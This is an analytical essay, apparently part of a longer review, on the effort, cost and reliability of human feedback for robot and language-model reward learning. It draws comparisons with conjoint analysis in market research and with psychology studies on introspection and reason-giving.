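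Twelve people each answered 50 practice questions and then 100 about each of two features, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. Afterwards, they rated models trained on different numbers of their answers, without knowing which was which.

| Answers used | Average rating (4 to 28) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 22.3 |
| 100 | 22.7 |

The last 50 questions improved the rating by only 0.4 points. The study didn't measure effort or frustration, and its only indication of time is the estimate participants read beforehand, 8 to 10 minutes for 100 questions. At that speed, stopping at 50 would have saved people four or five minutes per feature and barely lowered their rating of how well the model captured their preferences.

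Calibrating three features with 100 questions each would take 24 to 30 minutes before the first ordinary comparison. In simulations, rewards built on calibrated features were 4 to 15 percentage points more accurate after five ordinary comparisons than those from the best alternative, which had used the same number of preparatory questions. A person can also reuse a calibrated feature when teaching another task, so the preparation makes more sense for a household robot that will learn many tasks than for a robot that will learn only one.

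### Building a scene that shows the difference

The robot in Tung, Kumar and colleagues' *CRED* (2026) gives no instructions about features. It builds pairs that make a difference easy to see.

1. It draws possible sets of weights from its current belief and keeps the ones that differ most from one another.
2. For each set, it works out the best path for someone with those preferences.
3. It scores every pair of paths by information gain and keeps the best.
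4. It repeats this in altered versions of the scene, and shows the pair and scene with the highest score.

Suppose a delivery robot needs to find out how much a user dislikes asphalt, but the shortest route on the map has none. Almost everyone would choose that route, so asking the user to pick a route would tell the robot little. In a simulated version of the map, the robot can cover the shortest route in asphalt and offer a longer one over paving stones. The choice then depends on how much extra distance the user would accept to avoid asphalt.

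Tung and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is perfect. With simulated users, the final averages were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a table and 0.906 for delivery routes. For the coffee and delivery tasks, they then had 25 people answer six questions per task with each of three methods. The table shows medians.

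| Measure | CRED | Random paths in random scenes | Paths near the robot's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| NASA-TLX | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Easy to choose (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED did significantly better in every row, except that its accuracy on the table task was not significantly better than that of random paths. The paper doesn't give the range of its workload scores, but they can't be on the 0 to 100 scale that Merker and colleagues used, so 1.83 can't be compared directly with 17.

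The questions were probably easier because every CRED path is the best one under some reward, so it looks purposeful. Random paths can wander for no apparent reason, and the researchers say people found them harder to interpret. The random-path method also chose its pairs by information gain, as in Bıyık and colleagues' work on easy questions, so a good selection rule is not enough if the available paths are confusing. The comparisons in the 2018 driving pilot may have been clearer for a similar reason, since every drive was the best possible under some reward.

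The accuracy figures depend on how people read their instructions. Participants in the delivery task were told that the robot should avoid asphalt and that grass might use more energy. The "true" weights are more exact, making one kilometre of asphalt as bad as two of grass. A participant who chose three kilometres of grass over one of asphalt followed the instructions but moved the model away from the reward that counted as correct. This may partly explain why accuracy was lower for the delivery task than for the table task.

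Searching over both scenes and paths takes a lot of computing, which the researchers list as a limitation, so people may have to wait for each question.

### When pointing changes the answer

Pointing out a feature helps if it lets people act on preferences they already have, but does harm if they start to treat the feature as important because the program mentioned it. The program would then learn the effect of its own prompting as if it were their preference.

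Suppose a person judges two clips with FARPLS. Clip A moves more smoothly, which is worth 0.30 to her, and clip B uses less power, which is worth 0.12. Without any prompting, she would pick A. But a chart about power makes her treat power use as three times as important, so B is now worth 0.36 and she picks it. The same chart appears when the pair comes up again, and she picks B again. This steering would raise the consistency score, the study's only objective measure of label quality.

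Some changes of mind are improvements. A person who missed the can hitting the table would presumably want to know about it. It is less clear that pointing out power usage helps, since 18 of 21 people hadn't considered it. One participant said he would use it when his main criteria couldn't separate two clips. That sounds reasonable, but the program estimates power by adding up how far the joints turn, so the number is rougher than he might expect from the label.

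Only FARPLS could show whether pointing out features shifted people's own preferences. It gave the charts to a random half of the participants, and both halves judged pairs from the same 30 videos. Lyu and colleagues could count how often each group chose the clip that used less power and check whether the groups differ mainly on pairs with a chart about power, but they don't report this. The comparison would show whether preferences shifted, but not whether people would approve of the shift after thinking it over.

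In Merker and colleagues' study, a steered answer would usually look like a correct one, because participants already had instructions to keep the mug away from the laptop and the person, and the robot always named one of those two distances. The study could have detected severe overweighting, since the learned paths would have scored badly on the other objectives, but not a preference that the robot had created. A small change would test for such a preference. The robot could claim to be uncertain about the distance to the apple on the table, which was not among the objectives. If people then began to choose paths by their distance from the apple, steering would be the likely cause.

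Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked everyone how the heat of the stove should affect the robot's distance from it, a question that suggests heat should matter. Because no group answered without this prompt, they can't measure its influence. The prompt didn't fully determine the answers, though. Seven of the 12 people said roughly that the robot should stay farther from a hotter stove, but the other five each wanted something different. One of them asked for a fixed circle around the stove and didn't mention heat.

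Six scenes in a row about asphalt could suggest to people that asphalt is important, even though CRED's questions don't name any feature. Tung and colleagues had already told people to avoid asphalt, so their accuracy measure couldn't detect this effect either. To test for it, they would need people with their own views on routes to make a final choice between finished routes on ordinary maps, much as Basu and colleagues' drivers chose between finished drives. If the questions had distorted people's preferences, the routes learned from their answers should lose some of their appeal in that final choice.

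## Judging language-model answers part by part or quality by quality

A program can measure how close a mug comes to a laptop, but someone has to judge whether an answer is accurate or helpful. A program also can't simply swap these qualities between answers, as it did with the features of mushrooms. Feature queries could be more tiring for text than for robots, since judging which answer is more accurate may require looking something up. But as with long driving clips, someone who has already read both answers may need little extra time to say what was wrong with one.

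### The price of an ordinary comparison

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper from the AI company Skywork, that fewer than 20 trained annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to compare each pair of answers. The estimated cost was $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The group produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and worked for about nine months. The annotators had a written guideline for each pair, looked up facts with a search engine and had a language model run any code.

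In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), workers compared all six pairs among four answers to a question in about six minutes, or one minute per pair. They earned about $16.50 an hour, or $0.28 per pair. One minute is probably low for a pair seen in isolation, because these workers could read each answer once and use it in three comparisons.

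Pay is a poor guide to effort. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), crowd workers earned $0.01 per comparison for judging which answer better fitted given weights on helpfulness and verbosity. A worker would have to answer every 2.2 seconds to earn $16.50 an hour at that rate, which is too fast to read two answers, so the workers either earned very little or skipped most of the reading.

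### Marking the errors in one answer

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether people could give more useful feedback by marking what was wrong with an answer. A small language model answered factual questions using passages from Wikipedia. Workers highlighted each faulty stretch of text, chose the type of error, noted any missing information and rewrote the answer to fix the problems. Two workers independently marked each of 300 answers.

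| Error | Unit of agreement | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.7 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 0.8 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.6 |

The last column is a rough correction for chance, based on how often each error appears in the training labels. The estimate for incorrect facts is the least certain, because workers did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant. By these estimates, workers agreed about as well on errors as Raghavan and colleagues' participants did on relevant words (0.68). Wu and colleagues say workers agreed less when comparing answers, but give no figure.

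Workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers applied labels only to whole sentences or parts of sentences. A simpler interface could let people click on a sentence instead of highlighting the exact words. This would presumably take less effort and lose little of the information the program used.

Marking and comparing both took about six minutes per question, and Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is no more burdensome than preferences. But the two tasks involved different amounts of reading.

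| | Marking errors | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers judged | 1 | 4 |
| Time per question | 6 min | 6 min |
| Time per answer judged | 6 min | 1.5 min |
| Most information possible | About 8 bits | 6.2 bits |

The last row counts one yes-or-no label for each part that workers checked, an average of about eight per answer. For comparisons, it counts the 75 ways to rank four answers when ties are possible. By this measure, a program could learn a similar amount from six minutes of either task. The marking time apparently includes the rewriting, so marking alone should be quicker.

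Neither figure includes training. Around 70 people submitted a five-question qualification task, and the researchers chose 15 of these people to give both kinds of feedback. The instructions for marking errors fill a page and define five kinds of faulty text. Less carefully chosen workers might take longer or agree less. The researchers report no ratings of effort or frustration, so the only evidence that the two tasks were equally burdensome is that they took equal time.

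### What the marked errors taught the model

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error, and another on the preferences. The preference model correctly predicted which of two new answers people would prefer only 57.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model for missing information picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time. This comparison makes the detailed feedback look better than it should, because a formula had generated the pairs for missing information from the workers' rewritten answers.

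They then trained language models with these rewards, and workers judged the models' answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on marked errors gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would arise only about 1% of the time. The model trained on marked errors also made fewer factual errors and included less irrelevant text.

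Workers' overall preferences were much closer. They preferred the answer from the model trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time and the other model's answer 24.5% of the time. By the same calculation, chance would produce a gap of that size about 29% of the time. So six minutes of marking per question clearly reduced the faults people marked, but it may not have produced answers they liked more.

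One reason may be that marking errors doesn't show how much each type matters. Feature answers about mushrooms didn't show how much each feature mattered either. Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves after trying many combinations, settling on 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers more complete but less relevant, and increased their average length by 46%. If users want different things, developers can change the weights without asking people to mark anything again. But someone still has to find out which weights people want, and one way is to have people compare whole answers.

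A separate test suggests that feedback showing where a fault lies helps a model learn, whether a person or a program supplies it. An automatic detector scored text for toxicity, either once at the end or after every sentence. Training on the final score reduced a model's toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, and training on the sentence scores reduced it to 0.081. The detector was the same in both cases, so the additional reduction came from more precise feedback.

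### Ratings, preferences and written reasons

Marking every error is slow, so developers may prefer to ask for one rating per quality. NVIDIA has published several datasets of this kind, called HelpSteer. For the data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), annotators first rated each of two answers on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer was better and by how much, and wrote why. Each annotator therefore gave ten ratings, one preference and one written reason per pair, and most pairs had three to five annotators.

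Annotators agreed only moderately on the preferences, with a kappa of 0.489 (weighted to count large disagreements more heavily than small ones). Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.843 by keeping the three most similar scores for each pair and dropping pairs where those three were far apart. For example, if four people gave scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer, the closest three still differ by 4, so the pair is dropped. Removing pairs with an average near zero brought kappa to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings.

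Discarding answers that disagree necessarily raises agreement, so 0.878 describes the cleaned dataset, not the reliability of one annotator. Cleaning also increases the human work behind each label. About 10,000 pairs yielded 7,118 usable ones, which works out at roughly four to seven individual judgements per usable label. A cost per judgement, like Skywork's, can therefore be well below the cost of a usable label.

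The ratings and preferences largely carried the same information, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in the two answers' helpfulness ratings. This is partly because the same people gave both the ratings and the preferences, one after the other. Preferences were most useful for breaking ties. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

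Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each type of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |
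| Preferences, with the verdict written as text | 90.0 |
| Preferences and reasons, both written as text | 88.1 |

Each score has a sampling error of at least half a point, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, rating four extra qualities required eight more answers per pair and gave no benefit on this test. Asking how much better an answer was seems to have helped, and it only required people to choose from more buttons. The researchers multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to this rating, so that the model learns more from the clear cases. If the model scores the better answer 0.5 higher, the loss is 0.47 when people called it "slightly better" and 1.42 when they called it "much better".

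Written reasons made the results worse, at least when a model had to learn to write similar reasons before giving its verdict. Another method might make better use of them, as the description models did for mushrooms. RewardBench is also a weak test of small improvements. Liu and colleagues found that when a model's score rises from about 80 to above 90, its results on other benchmarks don't reliably improve.

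Writing the reasons was probably the slowest part of the work, since they averaged 483 characters, which would take about 2.4 minutes to type at 40 words a minute. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited each reason to one or two sentences, and the average fell to 215 characters, or about 1.1 minutes of typing.

In keyword counts, 49.4% of these shorter reasons mentioned correctness, 49.5% mentioned coherence, and 31.2% mentioned length. All three figures were higher for the longer reasons in the earlier dataset. This is a problem for pragmatic inference, because whether people mention a quality depends partly on how much room they have. If someone limited to two sentences leaves out coherence, a program shouldn't infer that coherence made no difference.

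### Breaking answers into claims

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparison itself easier in *DxHF*. Their interface uses GPT-4 to split two answers into short claims that each contain one piece of information. It shows the claims side by side, prints the less relevant ones in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims. When people point at a claim, the interface highlights its counterpart in the other answer. They can also hide these features and read the original text.

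According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), people using DxHF can select claims and keywords while they compare two answers, but their final feedback is a binary preference. The program receives only that preference, so DxHF is more like the charts beside the robot videos than like a feature query.

In the main experiment, 160 people made five comparisons with DxHF and five with plain text, in varying order. Each time, they chose the answer they thought was more helpful, and the researchers counted the choice as accurate if it matched the label in a public dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with plain text (p = 0.03). People took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF.

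An improvement of 4.7 percentage points means one more matching answer in about every 21 comparisons, which together take more than six extra minutes with DxHF. But plain comparisons provide very little information. A choice that matches the label 61.6% of the time provides about 0.04 bits of information about it, and one that matches 66.3% of the time provides about 0.08. On this estimate, one comparison with DxHF gives as much information as two plain ones, so the interface saves time overall if a plain comparison takes more than 18 seconds. Plain comparisons almost certainly took longer than that, since each answer in the original selection had at least five sentences. The estimate leaves out the tutorial, and the true improvement could be considerably smaller or larger than 4.7 points.

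Accuracy is also less meaningful here than it was for mushrooms, because the labels record what earlier annotators preferred. A participant with unusual but sincere preferences would count as inaccurate. Wang and colleagues cite research attributing poor reward models to noise in this dataset.

The benefit was larger among less certain people. Among the 138 participants who rated their certainty below 5 out of 5, accuracy was 6.4 points higher with DxHF (p = 0.006). If the averages combine in the usual way, the other 22 did about 6 points worse with it. That would be a difference of only six or seven answers, so it could easily be chance, but it fits with comments that the extra information was distracting. Several participants said they would use DxHF for complicated questions and plain text for simple ones.

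Shi and colleagues did not use a workload questionnaire. Some participants wrote that DxHF made comparisons easier, while others found it more confusing, so the study does not clearly show how DxHF affects effort.

In a smaller experiment, 36 people used the full interface and versions with parts removed, making three comparisons with each, or 108 per version. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines between claims and 63% without the grey shading, so the reduced versions led to one and four fewer correct answers. People rated the full interface as more useful than the reduced ones (p = 0.02), but the experiment can't show which part improves accuracy.

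Splitting an answer into claims also hides some of its qualities. One participant warned that people might not "read the text as a whole", and the researchers consider the interface unsuitable for judging coherence, tone or style. This is a serious limitation, since coherence appeared in half of the reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The shading could also bias people's judgments, because a program decides which claims are relevant to the question. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not measure it.

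### When a model supplies the labels

Language models can now do much of the work of identifying which features matter, leaving people to decide which answer is better. In Liu and colleagues' study, models listed the qualities a good answer should have and wrote a guideline for judging it before annotators saw each pair. When people checked 500 of these, they rated the lists 4.5 out of 5 and the guidelines 4.0.

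This seems to have improved the labels. The researchers started with a reward model that had an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added data that people had checked in three different ways.

| What annotators had | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, with the qualities and the guideline | 1.1 |
| The same, with search engines and language models | 3.2 |

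Each condition used a different set of pairs, which alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points. The gain from the lists and guidelines is only slightly larger than that, while the gain from the tools is much larger. This suggests that the annotators' main difficulty was checking the answers rather than knowing what to look for.

The researchers also compared different ways of labelling with their own verified labels.

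| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People produced the verified labels with help from language models, so the test favours methods that also combine people and models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better, especially on objective pairs. Even so, the models alone were 6 points behind people on objective pairs and 13 points behind on subjective ones. Filtering data with models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering.

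People checked fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset, or less than 2%. Models labelled the rest based on those judgements. In a sample budget, the researchers assume $0.50 for a label that a person has verified and $0.05 for one from a model that has seen similar human labels.

Some projects don't use people for labelling. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 language models and used another large model as the judge. For each question, the program estimates how good every answer is and how uncertain that estimate is. One of its methods draws a plausible score for each answer and picks the answer with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. The judge compares only those two. Models trained on datasets built this way did as well as or better than models trained with earlier methods,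 with as little as one sixth of the labelled data.

These pairs have a large expected difference in quality, so they should also be easy for people to judge. Under information gain, such a pair would often be a wasted question, like the choice between a crash and a safe drive. Here, though, the program already has a fair idea of which answer is better and needs clear examples of good and bad answers to train on. If the saving carried over to human judges, it would matter most in fields such as medicine, where an hour of an expert's time is expensive. Melikidze and colleagues tested it only with a model as the judge.

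Human expertise still matters when judging a pair of answers takes knowledge that neither ordinary annotators nor models have. Liu and colleagues found that models with tools checked mathematics and code more efficiently than their annotators did. They also used models for pairs that only specialists could judge, because they could not pay for experts. Without an expert, nobody can tell how often the model is wrong on those pairs.

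Judgments of personal taste are harder to delegate because there is nothing to look up. Liu and colleagues told annotators to follow the guideline for each pair instead of their own preferences, and acknowledge that this may miss minority views. Wang and colleagues' cleaning has a similar effect when it drops the answer that differs most from the others. Both methods make sense for a model that must serve everyone, but if the model should suit one person, the discarded answers may be the ones that matter, and that person would have to supply at least some of them.

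## Buying decisions: whether stated importance matches choice

Feature queries assume that people know what matters to them and can say it. Market researchers have tested this since the 1970s, because a company may build the product people describe, only for them to buy a different one. In their experiments, stated importance has predicted choices about as well as weights inferred from judgements of whole products. Psychologists have tested whether people can explain a single choice, and found some striking mistakes in their explanations.

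### Two sets of weights for one buyer

Consumer research calls features attributes. In the self-explicated approach, a buyer rates how desirable each level of an attribute is, from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best, and then divides 100 points among the attributes by importance. The value of a level, or its part-worth, is

part-worth = importance × desirability / 10

and a product scores the sum of its part-worths. Conjoint analysis starts from the other end. The buyer rates, ranks or chooses between whole products, and a program finds the weights that best reproduce those judgements. Learning a reward model from comparison queries works in much the same way.

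A teaching note from MIT Sloan illustrates conjoint analysis with a handheld GPS. The example here uses three of the device's attributes and invented answers. A hiker gives 40 points to accuracy (within 5 feet instead of 50), 35 to battery life (32 hours instead of 12) and 25 to price ($150 instead of $250). The hiker then rates four devices.

| Accuracy | Battery | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
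| 5 feet | 32 hours | $150 | 10 |
| 5 feet | 12 hours | $250 | 3 |
| 50 feet | 32 hours | $250 | 2 |
| 50 feet | 12 hours | $150 | 5 |

The two cheap devices average 7.5 and the two expensive ones 2.5, so the lower price adds 5 points. The same subtraction gives 3 points for accuracy and 2 for battery life.

| | Stated weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 30% |
| Battery life | 35% | 20% |
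| Price | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a shop offers two new devices, both accurate to 5 feet. One has the long battery and costs $250, and the other has the short battery and costs $150. The long-battery device scores higher under the stated weights, 75 to 65, but the cheaper device scores higher under the inferred weights, 8 to 5. The hiker's purchase is evidence about which method was right.

Real gaps can be just as large. Green and Srinivasan (1990), in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, describe MBA students who ranked salary sixth among what they wanted in a job, although conjoint analysis put it first. They suspect that people understate factors that are awkward to admit. *On Job Attribute Preferences among Graduates under Conjoint Analysis* also found a significant difference between stated and conjoint weights among 307 graduate students. Their conjoint weights put career development first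 and the match between job and interests last. Such disagreements don't show which set of weights is wrong.

Conjoint weights have faults too. The hiker's four ratings fit the model exactly, so a careless rating would directly distort the weights. Commercial studies of the 1980s often had a similar problem, since they typically asked for ratings of 16 products with eight attributes at three levels each, which means estimating 17 numbers from 16 answers. The weights also depend on which levels are included. In one case that Green and Srinivasan report, adding two intermediate prices raised the importance of price by seven percentage points, even though the price range stayed the same. Robots that learn from comparisons could have a similar problem if the program shows many variations of one feature and few of another.

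### Which weights predict choices better

By 1990, studies comparing conjoint analysis with stated weights had produced mixed results. Green and Srinivasan count three in which conjoint analysis predicted better and two in which stated weights did. In another study, from 1988, Srinivasan asked MBA students about their preferences several months before they chose a job. Their stated weights predicted their choices slightly better than a form of conjoint analysis had predicted those of the previous year's students, but the difference was not significant. None of the 54 students took a job with a feature they had called totally unacceptable. In two other studies, however, a significant share of people did not rule out every product with a feature they had called totally unacceptable.

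Some evidence from real markets also supports conjoint analysis. It forecast that AT&T would have 8% of the market for data terminals four years after launch, and the actual share was just under 8%. This is only one forecast, and companies may be less willing to publish their failures.

Green and Srinivasan concluded that the two methods predict about equally well. They recommended conjoint analysis for up to about six attributes and methods with at least some self-explication for ten or more, because people simplify when product descriptions are long. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2003), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, likewise note that studies often do not find the expected advantage of conjoint analysis, while stated weights take less time and money.

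Asking people both to state their weights and to judge whole products does not always predict better than using one method alone. Green and Srinivasan review seven tests in which people stated their weights and also judged a few whole products. The combination predicted better than stated weights alone in six tests, but worse than full conjoint analysis in five. In a 1997 study by Srinivasan and Park, people stated their weights and then judged products that varied only in the attributes most important to them. The stated weights alone predicted slightly better than the combination, though not significantly.

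*Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011) provides the clearest figures on time. In its first study, 151 people, mostly students, ranked the four cameras in each of two sets. They then completed an interview about 12 attributes, and the researchers checked how often the weights from the interview predicted the camera ranked first. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

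| Method | What people did after rating the levels | First choice predicted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings | Rated each attribute from 1 to 7 | 45% | Not timed separately |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | The same, then compared 21 pairs of partly described cameras | 40% | 14 min 27 s |
| Fast polyhedral method | The same, with another rule for choosing the pairs | 44% | 21 min 36 s |
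| Adaptive self-explication | Ranked the attributes, then split 100 points between pairs of them | 61% | 15 min 6 s |

The same 99 people rated the importance of features and then compared cameras. Adding the answers from the 21 comparison questions made the predictions slightly worse, at about 42% on average, though the change was not significant.

The method in the last row did much better because it made people trade features off against each other. People who rate features one at a time can call all of them important, so the weights come out too similar. Someone who splits 100 points between resolution and price has to give up points on one to favour the other, and a split of 75 to 25 means resolution is three times as important. The variation among each person's weights was about twice as large with this method as with ratings.

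Twelve attributes make 66 possible pairs, so the program selects a few.

1. It asks about the attributes that the person ranked highest, lowest and in the middle.
2. It estimates the attributes in between by drawing a straight line through the known weights.
3. For each gap, it works out the largest total error that the straight line could cause: the difference in weight between the two ends × the number of attributes in between / 2.
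4. It asks two questions about the attribute in the middle of the worst gap, and repeats the process.

One person's first answers gave weights of 21.4 for resolution, 8.5 for battery life and 0.7 for video clips. Four attributes ranked between resolution and battery life, where the largest possible error was 25.8, and five ranked between battery life and video clips, where it was 19.5. The program therefore asked next about price, which was in the middle of the first group.

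With this selection, seven splits predicted as well as the full average of 17.8 and would have shortened the interview to an estimated 12 minutes 40 seconds, which implies that each further split took about 13.5 seconds. A ranking and a single split together predicted 52% of first choices, more than any of the other three methods. People enjoyed the splits more than comparing cameras (p = 0.05), but they found adaptive conjoint analysis clearer, and their difficulty ratings did not differ significantly.

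The advantage was smaller in the second study, in which 189 people evaluated laptops described by 14 attributes. Adaptive self-explication predicted 54% of first choices and adaptive conjoint analysis 46%. When the researchers used a statistical method that also draws on other people's answers, the figures were 55% and 51%, and the difference was no longer significant. Netzer and Srinivasan were testing their own method, and the choices were rankings of described products, not purchases.

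These results suggest that a preference-learning program could reduce the burden on people by asking them to rank the features once and split points between a few of them, instead of asking about features after every pair. The comparison with buying decisions is weakest for features that are hard to judge from a description. For example, a shopper can read that a battery lasts 32 hours, but a driver has to watch a clip to know what a gap of two car lengths feels like.

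Overlapping features are another risk. Green and Srinivasan give the example of a car buyer who rates both "gas mileage" and "economy". A buyer who gives 20 points to each may have given 40 to one concern, but can notice the overlap when judging whole cars. A robot that asks separately about "smoothness" and "gentleness" could also count one concern twice.

### When the range of prices changes

A buyer can't say definitely how important price is without knowing how much prices differ. Suppose a better camera is worth $200 to someone buying a phone. If the phones in the shop cost between $200 and $300, choosing the cheapest saves at most $100, so price should get half the weight of the camera. If they cost between $200 and $600, price should get twice the weight of the camera. Range insensitivity means that the buyer's stated weight hardly changes between the two cases. The table shows the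 result if the buyer splits the points equally between price and camera both times.

| Prices in the shop | Correct weight on price | Stated weight on price | What the stated weight implies the camera is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to $300 | 33% | 50% | $100 |
| $200 to $600 | 67% | 50% | $400 |

This buyer should take the better camera if it costs $150 extra. The weights stated in the first shop predict a refusal, and those stated in the second predict a purchase, even though the buyer gave the same answer in both shops.

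Experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjusted their importance judgements too little when an attribute's range changed. Experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found that the weights responded better to changes in range when the method made people think about explicit trade-offs.

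Green and Srinivasan think people may rate a feature's importance based on products they have experienced rather than the range of levels in the survey. To address this, Srinivasan asked how valuable it would be to go from the worst level to the best, such as from a price of $600 to $200. The importance ratings in the camera study used this wording and still predicted only 45% of first choices.

When a driver has to name the feature most responsible for a choice, the relevant range is the difference between the two clips on each feature. Suppose the driver puts a weight of 1.0 on the gap to other cars and 0.5 on speed, and clip B is better by 0.1 on the gap and by 0.6 on speed. Speed contributes 0.3 to the preference and the gap only 0.1, so the right answer is "speed". A driver who always thinks of the gap as the important feature may name it anyway. The program would then infer that the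 gap matters more than six times as much as speed, when the true ratio is two.

This error may be less common with clips than with surveys, because the driver has just seen how much the clips differ. Researchers could check this by counting how often people name a feature that barely differs between the two clips.

### Explaining a choice after making it

People were fairly good at picking the words that identify a topic for text classifiers, but it is harder to verify what they say about which of their own wishes led to a choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no access to the causes of their choices. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row.

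| Position | Far left | Second | Third | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |

If position made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with plausible theories about why someone would usually like a thing. In some of their studies, outsiders who had only heard about the situation guessed the same reasons that participants gave. If people explained their preferences between driving clips this way, a feature query would add little, because a language model could supply the plausible reason without taking up anyone's time.

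Critics soon questioned how broadly the conclusion applied. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that participants in many of these experiments saw only one version of the materials, so they could not observe how a different version would have changed their answer. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report what they are currently thinking about but are less reliable when asked afterwards about causes they never attended to. On their account, a driver who notices one car pulling up close behind another in a clip can say so, particularly just after watching it.

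Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, offer a different explanation of the stockings result. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good as their favourite so far. That rule favours the last pair. A shopper who followed it and said "I chose by quality" would have described the rule correctly, and would have been right that they were not judging the pairs by position.

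The stockings also had no differences that a person could name, so the experiment resembles a comparison between two identical clips. It shows that people may invent a reason when there is none, which is another argument for a skip button. It is weaker evidence about pairs with large, visible differences.

Another experiment showed that people can give reasons for choices they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice anyway, sometimes by describing a feature that only the rejected face had. An interface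 that replays the chosen clip before asking for a reason could therefore prompt people to describe features they see in the clip, whether or not those features influenced their choice.

More recently, however, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, compared people's accounts of how they had weighed features with models fitted to their choices, and found the accounts fairly accurate. Their task is closer to a feature query than the stocking and face tasks are, because the options differed in several features that people could see and name. It also covered a whole series of choices, and people may know which features they generally rely on but be wrong about which one decided a particular pair.

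### When giving reasons changes the judgement

A feature query could also do harm by changing what people prefer. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about something unrelated. All then rated the jams. The average correlation with the tasters' ranking was 0.11 for students who had analysed their reasons, compared with 0.55 for those who had not.

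Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people name whatever is easy to put into words, such as lumpiness, and then adjust their liking to fit. In a second experiment, students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons or rated every attribute of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. Rating everything seemed to make the courses look more alike. Asking about every feature, as the mushroom study did, could have this effect on people judging by their own tastes.

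Students may sincerely disagree with the experts about jam. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson et al., 1993) addresses this objection by measuring students' satisfaction with a poster they chose to take home. Those who first explained their reasons tended to choose different posters from those who didn't, and they were less satisfied a few weeks later.

The effect of giving reasons depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that it made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at a task that rewarded analysis. Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015), in *On Making the Right Choice*, found no evidence in an experiment with 399 people that they made better complex choices after being distracted than after thinking, and attributed many of the earlier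 positive results to small samples. That experiment didn't test writing down reasons, so it doesn't refute the jam result, but it is a reason to be cautious about a finding from 49 students.

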